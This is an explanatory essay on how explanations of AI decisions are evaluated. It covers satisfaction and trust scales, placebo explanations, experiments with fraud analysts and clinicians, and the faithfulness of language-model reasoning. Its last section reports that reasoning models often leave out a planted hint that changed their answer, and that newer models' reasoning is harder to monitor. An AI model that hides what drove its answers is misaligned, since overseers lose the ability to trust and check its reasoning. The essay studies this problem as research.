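Second, eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The first figure is above the published scale's maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. The difference was large but fell just short of statistical significance (p < 0.08). The bad explanations were deliberately poor, with sparse content, irrelevant details and some false statements. The test therefore gives some evidence that the scale can detect a clumsy explanation of a familiar device, but none that it can detect a polished, false explanation of a model.

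### What internal consistency shows

Hoffman and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for the scale. Alpha measures internal consistency, or how far the answers to different items rise and fall together. For k items, it is:

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances ÷ variance of the total score)

A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, but not what that is. Suppose each fraud analyst rates the panel by mood alone, so that a cheerful analyst answers 5 on all eight items and a tired one answers 2. If each item has variance v, the eight variances add up to 8v, while the total score, which is eight times any one answer, has variance 64v. Alpha is then 8/7 × (1 − 1/8) = 1, which indicates perfect consistency even though the questionnaire measures only the analysts' mood.

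People's overall impression of an explanation may have a similar effect. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses ratings of 30 scenarios on qualities such as feasibility, completeness and trust. Scenarios rated highly on one quality tended to be rated highly on most of the others. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether good counterfactuals are good in every way or people form one opinion and repeat it.

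### Trust

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury designed a trust questionnaire for automation in general that is now the most widely used one in research on people and AI. It has seven items about trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five about distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". *Metrics for Explainable AI* notes that the first four distrust items all seem to mean the same thing, which easily produces a high Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency.

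Researchers often reverse the distrust answers and average all twelve items into one trust score. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is justified. In their online experiment, 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and filled in the questionnaire. Separate scales for trust and distrust fitted the answers acceptably, while a single scale running from distrust to trust fitted them poorly.

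Averaging the trust and distrust items can hide what people think. On a seven-point scale, someone with strong mixed feelings who answers 6 to every item gets a combined score of 4.3, almost the same as the 4.0 of someone with no opinion who answers 4 to every item. Mixed feelings are reasonable in fraud review, where an analyst may trust the model on ordinary purchases and be wary of it on gift cards.

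A higher trust score isn't necessarily better, either. Scharowski and colleagues argue that explanations should increase trust in systems that deserve it and distrust in systems that don't. To test this, an evaluator needs at least one good model and one bad one, and must check whether explanations widen the gap between their trust ratings. Because trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour, the evaluator also needs to observe how much people rely on the models. An analyst can report little trust in a model's score and still follow it every time.

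### People who overrate their understanding

Questions about understanding are limited because people may be wrong about how much they understand. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, where people without technical training saw explanations of single outputs. According to a later paper by Shymanski, Brue and Sen, the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding the model, and they rated their understanding lower after taking a test of it. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate one's understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

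The fraud panel could produce the illusion. An analyst reads that a new device and a mismatched address raised one payment's score, which seems to explain the model. The analyst doesn't notice that the panel never covered payments with a new device and a matching address until asked about one.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compares what people thought they could do with what they could actually do. In its preliminary results, explanations based on Shapley values (the kind that SHAP computes) made people feel that they knew how to change an outcome, but only counterfactual explanations and transparent models significantly helped them to do so. A list of important features may not contain the information needed to change an outcome, even if it seems to. In the panel, for example, the new device accounts for 70 points, but switching to a familiar device might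 lower the score by much more, because most of the rise came from the combination of device and address.

How satisfied people feel can also differ from how informed they feel. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, had 80 students play patients of a simulated medical AI over six imaginary weeks. The AI first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause of the symptoms, and later changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease. One group received reasons for each decision, another received only a tutorial at the start on how the system worked, and a third received no explanation.

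Giving reasons for each decision raised satisfaction mainly around the time the diagnosis changed. The tutorial did not raise satisfaction, although it had warned people that a first diagnosis could be wrong. But at the end, both groups with explanations agreed more strongly than the third group that they understood why the system had changed its diagnosis. A satisfaction survey alone would have made the tutorial look useless, and one given only in the last week might also have missed the benefit of the reasons. The final answers were self-ratings, though, so they don't show whether the tutorial improved people's understanding.

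### Empty explanations

An empty or "placebic" explanation has the form of an explanation but contains no new information. The name comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. Evaluators can use such explanations like placebos in a medical trial. If people rate an empty explanation as highly as a real one, their ratings do not reflect the information in the real one.

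Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested explanations with 189 online participants, who chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their Social Security pensions. Claiming later brings larger payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends on how long the person will live and, for couples, also on the spouse. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group of 63 got only the answer. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The third got the answer with what the researchers call an actionable explanation, such as that this person will live long and so should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

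| Group | Average error in the test (years) |
| --- | --- |
| No explanation | 2.87 |
| Empty explanation | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanation | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the empty group (p = 0.0025). It also made smaller errors than the group without explanations, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.073), and earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than that group (p = 0.036).

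The questionnaires showed no significant differences between the groups. Participants rated their satisfaction with the practice, and those who had received explanations also rated the AI and how much its explanations had helped them. Shymanski and colleagues also checked whether the ratings for the two kinds of explanation were equal to within half a point on the seven-point scale, and could establish this only for satisfaction with the AI. The actionable group rated the explanations as somewhat more helpful (p = 0.091), and a larger sample might have confirmed the difference. The surveys were therefore less sensitive than the test, but they may still have detected a difference.

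Two of the three ratings did correlate with people's own results. Those who made smaller errors tended to be more satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39 between rating and error) and to find the explanations more helpful (−0.32). The researchers' interpretation is that people who did well liked whatever they had received. This may be because the test displayed the error and the bonus after every answer, so participants knew how they had done before they reached the questionnaire.

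*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports an earlier, similar experiment by the same researchers on chess puzzles. One empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while an actionable one pointed out that the pawn attacked the king and rook at once. The actionable group again beat the empty group in the test, and the survey answers again showed no differences. This evidence is weaker because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, and the actionable group didn't significantly beat the group without explanations.

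In both experiments, empty explanations satisfied people no more than no explanation did, though the researchers had predicted that they would. These results don't support the common fear that people will welcome any explanation at all. Both experiments also tested how well people learned a task from explanations the researchers had written, which is different from overseeing a model. But in oversight too, explanations have raised fraud analysts' confidence and dermatologists' trust without improving their decisions more than the model's output alone did. In another experiment, ratings tracked performance only when the explanations were fully correct.

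### Why ratings capture plausibility

As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who don't know how a model works can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. This would be true even if ratings and performance always agreed. Using more participants or better-worded questions would measure plausibility more precisely, but would still not measure fidelity.

An experienced user may know something about the model. An analyst who has seen the shop's system accept hundreds of payments from new devices has grounds to doubt a panel that lists the device as the cause. But that evidence comes from the model's behaviour, which the evaluator could check directly by changing the device and running the model again. The analyst's rating mixes this knowledge with everything else that makes an explanation appealing. Chromik and Schuessler note that people tend to accept explanations that fit their prior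 beliefs, and prefer those with fewer causes.

Designers can deliberately fit explanations to people's beliefs. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked ten people how they recognise fake product reviews. The participants mentioned signs such as contradictions, excessive detail and a promotional tone. The researchers put these signs into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified reviews as real or fake and explained its classifications in those terms. In a second instruction, they told it to make the explanation convincing and trustworthy.

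They then recruited 166 people online and showed each of them six reviews. Each review appeared beside ChatGPT's written explanation and a copy of the review in which colours marked how much each word had contributed to a different classifier's output. Participants rated which explanation was better on a five-point scale, which the researchers coded from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

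| Quality | Average preference |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Mental effort (positive = writing took less) | 0.83 |

The written explanations were rated better on all six qualities, but these six results are not independent. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, and trust had correlations of at least 0.95 with both. The scales were internally consistent, with alphas from 0.71 to 0.88, yet most could not be distinguished from one another. Naveed and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which one general impression influences every answer. Mental effort was more distinct, with correlations of only 0.21 to 0.35 with the other qualities. Its two items asked which explanation was more demanding and which took more work to make sense of. Workload may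 therefore be worth asking about even when the other questions are redundant.

The study is good evidence that online shoppers prefer written reasons to coloured words when judging reviews. The comparative format suits this purpose because participants saw both styles for the same review and didn't have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means. Their comments help explain the preference, as several complained that the highlighting never showed why a word mattered.

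The study can't show that the written explanations are more faithful, because nobody tested this and the two styles explained different models. It also doesn't show that they help people spot fake reviews, because the researchers asked participants whether an explanation had helped them decide but didn't measure whether they decided correctly. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only perceptions, and recommend pairing such ratings with tests of whether an explanation is consistent with the model.

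### The case for measuring satisfaction

An explanation can't help people who refuse to use the system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* suggests that the most direct test of a system with explanations may be how easily its intended users can be persuaded to accept it. It notes that the developers of early medical systems added explanations because doctors would not accept unexplained diagnoses. Alam and Mueller cite an early survey in which both physicians and non-physicians most wanted such systems to be able to explain a diagnosis, and rated avoiding wrong diagnoses among the least important abilities. Alam and Mueller think an average system with good explanations might lead to healthier patients than a perfect one without them, since patients may ignore unexplained advice.

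This is a good reason to measure satisfaction, but satisfaction serves here as a proxy for adoption, which a company can observe directly once it has deployed a system. The shop could record how often analysts open the panel, or whether they keep it on when they have the choice. Ratings are most useful before deployment, when a poor score can be an early sign of a fault unrelated to the explanation's content. In the chess experiment, the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, and Shymanski and colleagues think this may have annoyed participants.

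The other argument is that people can be owed an explanation as a matter of respect, whether or not it is useful. Someone refused a loan can reasonably expect the bank to say why, even if the reasons will change nothing. The law sometimes requires this, as with the notices that American lenders must send. Such an explanation would appear worthless in an experiment that measured only whether decisions improved. Asking applicants whether they feel they have had a proper answer would be a more relevant measure.

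Satisfaction can't be the only test of an explanation. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) requires of explanations, experts examined SHAP charts for a decision about a customer. Some found the charts uninformative or too difficult. Yet one conceded that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because they would know where to inquire further. An unsatisfying explanation may thus still serve a legal purpose. A lender that owes applicants its reasons must give the real ones, but applicants may be satisfied with a clear, courteous and false account and never learn that they had grounds to object.

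## Experiments with experts doing their own work

Amarasinghe and colleagues set four requirements for an application-grounded experiment. People should do the same task they will do with the system in practice, and the measure of success should reflect the aim of that work. The data should come from where the system will run. The participants should already do the job. The design should isolate what the explanations add and include enough cases to detect a difference.

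### Separating the explanation from the prediction

A system with explanations helps people in two ways, because it shows them the model's output as well as the reasons for it. To separate the two, an experiment needs at least three arms, or conditions:

- the data alone
- the data and the model's output
- the data, the output and the explanation

The difference between the first two arms is the value of the model. The difference between the last two is the incremental effect of the explanation:

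incremental effect = performance with data, output and explanation − performance with data and output

An experiment can't measure what explanations add unless it includes an arm in which participants see the prediction alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous lack of oxygen in the blood. The anaesthetists did better with a system that showed a predicted risk and a SHAP explanation than they did from their own knowledge. But they never saw the prediction alone, which could account for the whole improvement, so the experiment is good evidence that the system helped but doesn't show whether the explanations contributed.

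*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, with an AI prediction, and with both a prediction and a saliency map. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. Without the prediction-only arm, the researchers might have mistakenly credited explainable AI with the full gain of 6 percentage points. The prediction accounted for 5.2 of those points, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant.

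An experiment can also include a placebo arm with uninformative explanations, to check whether any extra panel on the screen helps by making people slow down and think.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues ran the three-arm design at the online shop whose fraud model has been the example so far. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 past payments with scores in the range where the model is uncertain. They saw 200 payments with the data only, then 200 with the score added, then 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent, and the analysts could only accept or reject them.

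| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

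The score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy almost to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, though the analysts still did best with no AI at all. The evidence that explanations helped is weak. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the explanations and the score alone.

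Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several members of the first team, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and payments they had not seen. They kept the true fraud rate of 15% and used 500 payments per arm. They also let the analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they would at work. In two placebo arms, the analysts saw panels that looked like explanations. One panel listed random features from the model, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the house number or the last two digits of the internet address, with red and green assigned at random.

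The biggest change was in how they measured success. At a fraud rate of 15%, someone who accepts every payment is right 85% of the time, which is more accurate than the analysts were in any arm. Accuracy also gives the same weight to a stolen laptop as to a blocked sale of a paperback. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the shop loses through wrong decisions:

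percent dollar regret = [Σ (β + δλ)v over blocked honest payments + Σ αv over accepted frauds] ÷ [Σ (1 + λ)v over all honest payments]

Here v is the value of a payment. The researchers set the other values from sales records and conversations with the analysts:

- λ = 3 is the customer's expected future business, as a multiple of this payment.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a wrongly blocked customer gives up on the purchase.
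- δ = 0.1 is the chance that the customer never comes back.
- α = 3 is the cost of a missed fraud, including lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. (The paper prints it as −3 because it is a loss, but the formula needs the positive number.)

An honest payment of $100 is therefore worth $400 to the shop. Blocking it costs $80 on average, and accepting a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300. Suppose two analysts each review 20 payments of $100, of which 3 are fraudulent, and both are 90% accurate. One catches every fraud but blocks two honest customers, for a regret of 160 ÷ 6,800, or 2.4%. The other blocks no honest customers but misses two frauds, for a regret of 600 ÷ 6,800, or 8.8%.

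When an analyst passed a payment to a senior colleague, the researchers counted the decision as correct but added ten minutes to the time.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
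| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

This time the score saved the analysts 28 seconds per payment, probably in large part because they passed on only 2.2% of payments instead of 5.9%. Accuracy rose significantly, but regret hardly changed, because the improvement came mainly from blocking fewer honest customers, an error that costs less than approving a fraudulent payment. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the highest regret.

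None of the explanations significantly reduced regret, and the analysts took 6 to 16 seconds longer with them than with the score alone. The slowdown was significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter but not for LIME. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. The analysts rated the quality of the information much lower with the placebos, but the difference had no clear effect on their decisions.

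### Why the conclusions changed

Part of the reason is arithmetic. In the first experiment the analysts missed most of the fraud in every arm, which is very costly for accuracy when half the payments are fraudulent. Suppose they had made errors at the same rates in a queue with 15% fraud:

accuracy = 0.15 × share of fraud caught + 0.85 × (1 − share of honest payments blocked)

This gives 77% with the data only, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. The result with explanations is now higher than with the data alone, although the analysts' behaviour is the same.

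The arithmetic doesn't explain why the score hurt accuracy in one experiment and improved it in the other, since it still leaves the score 5 points behind the data alone. The analysts may have judged badly in the first experiment because they expected much less fraud than they got. In the second, the option to pass on doubtful payments may have helped. The difference could also be due to chance, because the first experiment had only 200 payments in each of these two arms, and the drop in accuracy was close to the 0.10 threshold for significance (p = 0.08). Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all these things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Their experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and closer to the real job.

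The experiment had only three analysts, but they were all the analysts the company had for this work, so the results are directly relevant to it. Each analyst worked in every arm, and the researchers assigned payments to arms at random, so differences between the arms can't be due to differences in the analysts' skill.

The results are much weaker evidence about fraud analysts in general, because with only three people, one person's habits can shift an average. In interviews afterwards, one analyst reported ignoring explanations that didn't make sense and working faster as a result, while another read and double-checked them. The study also can't show whether beginners would benefit more, or whether the analysts would have learned to use the panel over several months with feedback on their mistakes.

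Another weakness is that the analysts went through the stages in the same order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last. Practice should have made them faster, so the order probably doesn't explain why they slowed down when explanations were introduced. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, the analysts may have been slower with SHAP than with the random panel only because they had learned to ignore the panel by the end.

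Explanations may still affect regret even though the difference was not significant, since each arm contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and around 40% with explanations. This drop could easily be chance, but it could also be real harm, and the results don't rule out a modest benefit either.

### Diagnosis and treatment

Medical experiments usually have more participants than the fraud studies, but their tasks are further from daily work. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. The AI's explanations named features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns, and outlined them on the image. Clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis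 and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and the explanation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a clinician identifies correctly. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), but the explanations raised clinicians' confidence by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%.

The team's later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), used a more accurate AI that showed only the explanation it was most confident in. Participants gave a diagnosis without also rating their confidence and trust. This time, explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

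This is some of the better evidence that explanations can help experts, but the effect is small. Each dermatologist saw 16 images, so a gain of 2.8 percentage points is less than half an image per person. The order of the conditions may also have contributed to the gain. Everyone diagnosed the images with the AI alone, then did so again with explanations at least two weeks later. The researchers address the concern about memory by citing evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images, but people might also do better the second time because they are used to the task or try harder. Starting half the participants with explanations would have separated these effects.

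In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 past patients, and the researchers compared these doses with those chosen by three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 with both the dose and an explanation. The overall improvement was significant, but the additional improvement from the explanation was not. Less experienced clinicians improved the most.

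He and colleagues also tried faulty explanations on ten cases, made by shuffling the features and their contributions. These weakened the benefit and sometimes reversed it, especially for junior doctors. The fraud analysts did about as well with placebos as with real explanations. A house number is irrelevant to fraud and easy to ignore, but a false claim about a patient's blood sugar might mislead a doctor. However, the test with doctors used only ten cases, and its measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so doctors could score worse simply by feeling less confident.

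The team had asked doctors to criticise the system's early explanations and then built the doctors' medical knowledge into the method as constraints. This made the explanations more plausible to experts, but it may have hidden cases where the model used the data in a medically unreasonable way.

The format of a language model's explanation can matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. The advice was a plain answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

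Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the plain answer (p = 0.040). The list of five diagnoses gave no significant advantage over working alone. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain answer (75%) or a list (65% for the first item), so some of the benefit may have come from better answers.

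Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, but it had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong. They point out that the second check excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. The experiment is good evidence that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step led to better diagnoses, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning caused the improvement.

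Explanations might be most valuable when a model has a hidden fault. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73.0%. When clinicians also saw heatmaps of the image regions the model had used, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a significant improvement over seeing the biased predictions alone. Most of the clinicians apparently didn't use misplaced heatmaps as a clue that the model was wrong.

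### Experiments and everyday practice

In most of these experiments, no real patient was waiting for a decision. The dermatologists saw photographs without any medical history, and half of the lesions in the 2025 study were cancers, a far higher share than in a clinic. The radiologists and the hospital clinicians worked on vignettes (short written cases with images). The insulin study is closer to practice because the hospital has used the system since 2022, but the researchers tested it on old records. Even the fraud analysts reviewed past payments, and one of them found this less stressful than the real job because there were fewer payments to review.

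Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies that evaluated explanations of medical images in a real or nearly real clinical workflow. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study reported a significant improvement in diagnosis across three medical centres. Two differing results from different specialties are too few to show what usually happens.

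The review rated only 8 of its 51 studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. To get this rating, a study had to meet at least four of five criteria for its type of design and include at least 20 clinicians. The rating reflects how well a study answers its own question, which may not be whether explanations improve decisions. Several of the eight mainly collected opinions, and one had participants who were not medical experts.

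Three of the eight experiments tested whether explanations helped clinicians make better decisions, and none found a benefit. Two were the experiments with neurosurgeons and with emergency physicians. In the third, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer, and their accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed.

This is much less encouraging than the review's overall count, in which 23 of 34 studies reported that explanations had a positive effect on decisions. Some of the studies compare explained AI with no AI, so the count mixes two kinds of comparison. It even includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result.

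### Pooled results

Reviews that cover more than medical imaging also find mixed effects. The newest, a 2026 scoping review titled *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies on explanations and performance, of which 5 reported an improvement, 6 no effect and 2 a decline. A count like this gives a study of eight clinicians the same weight as one of several hundred, and readers can mistake a small study that missed a real benefit for evidence that there is none.

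A meta-analysis deals with this by combining effect sizes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments, in medicine and elsewhere. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. This comparison is a harder test than the incremental effect, because an explanation can improve the decisions people make with AI and still leave those decisions worse than the AI's own.

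An earlier meta-analysis, reported in *Explain To Decide* (2023), combined 44 studies from nine papers and directly measured the effect of adding explanations to an AI's output. People did better when they had AI with explanations, but not significantly better than people who saw only the AI's output. Explanations were more effective for text than for tables of data. The result draws on few papers and is a rough average of very different tasks and methods.

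The average also hides some successes. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found that heatmaps improved domain experts' performance on visual inspection tasks, possibly because heatmaps are easy to check. An inspector can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a defect. A fraud analyst who reads that a new device raised the fraud score still has to work out whether the customer had a good reason to buy a new phone.

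### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. When there are only two possible answers, it determines how accurate the person's decisions are:

accuracy = p × f + (1 − p) × o

Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases, and a person follows 90% of its right outputs and overrules half of its wrong ones. The person's accuracy is 82%, with 72 points from following right outputs and 10 from overruling wrong ones. If an explanation makes the model more persuasive, the person might follow 95% of the right outputs but overrule only 30% of the wrong ones. Accuracy is then 76 + 6 points, still 82%. An experiment that reported only accuracy would show no effect, although the person now catches far fewer of the model's mistakes.

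Something like this may have happened in the 2024 dermatology study. Clinicians agreed with the AI 77.1% of the time without explanations and 79.5% with them. When the AI was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this second rise was not significant.

Spitzer and colleagues report how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, depending on whether its diagnosis and its explanation were right.

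| GPT-4's advice | Plain answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors accept good advice and reject bad advice. This holds against the list of five, which often misled radiologists, perhaps because five options looked like a complete set. But radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often with the plain answer as with the reasoning. They also followed right diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was wrong, so mistakes in the reasoning do not seem to have deterred them. These percentages are based on very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on only 4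 of the 20 when it reasoned step by step, and it erred on different cases in each format.

Other experiments on medical images provide little evidence that ordinary explanations protect people from a model's errors. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. In a larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions. In an eye-tracking experiment, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

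Explanations do not always increase overreliance. According to research cited in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit, and accept wrong advice when checking takes too much effort. On this account, an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking easier. Some studies in the 2026 scoping review also found that explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong, as good explanations should.

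Ud Din and colleagues review two small experiments designed to make people compare alternatives before deciding. In one, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust better matched the AI's performance. In the other, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

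## The three levels applied to language models

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can also ask for reasons afterwards. Both kinds of explanation are output from the same model, and they may leave out what determined the answer.

Other explanations describe the model's internal activity. At each position in a text, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which nobody can interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs each activation from a few "features" in a large learned set. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the usual reason for needing one, which is that a model is thought to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so each neuron helps represent many of them. Researchers then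 label each feature with a short description, usually written by another language model.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces prose instead of a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation matches the original.

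### Tests of written reasoning

The most common test of whether written reasoning is faithful uses a planted hint. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question with and without a cue. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give the example "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model reliably answers B with the cue and something else without it, the cue made the difference, and faithful reasoning should mention it:

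fidelity = hint-driven answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all hint-driven answers

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of them, the score is 25%. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen et al., 2025) reports average scores of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. With scores this low, readers can't rely on the reasoning to mention a hint that changed the answer. A high score would be less informative, because a model might mention an obvious hint and still omit subtle ones.

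Evaluators can also edit the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the model continue. If the answer never changes, the written steps probably did not determine it. But a model that notices the mistake and corrects it will also give its original answer, even though it is using the reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to read what the model writes after the edit as well as compare the answers.

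Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that many existing tests depend on models failing. Better models are misled by fewer hints and make fewer reasoning mistakes, so evaluators have little to score. Results from tests with hints may also be too narrow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

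Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning can therefore cover less and less of what a model does, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

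### Scores for descriptions of internal activity

Evaluators score a feature's description by checking whether it predicts when the feature is active. A reader, usually another language model, gets the description and some passages and picks out those that should activate the feature. In a finer version, the reader predicts how strongly each word activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

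The choice of test passages can greatly affect how good a description appears. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 passages and its description is "God". Using the description, the reader picks 90% of the active passages and 10% of the inactive ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, the reader is 90% accurate. But in the full collection, the reader would pick 90 active passages and 990 inactive ones, so only one pick in twelve would be right.

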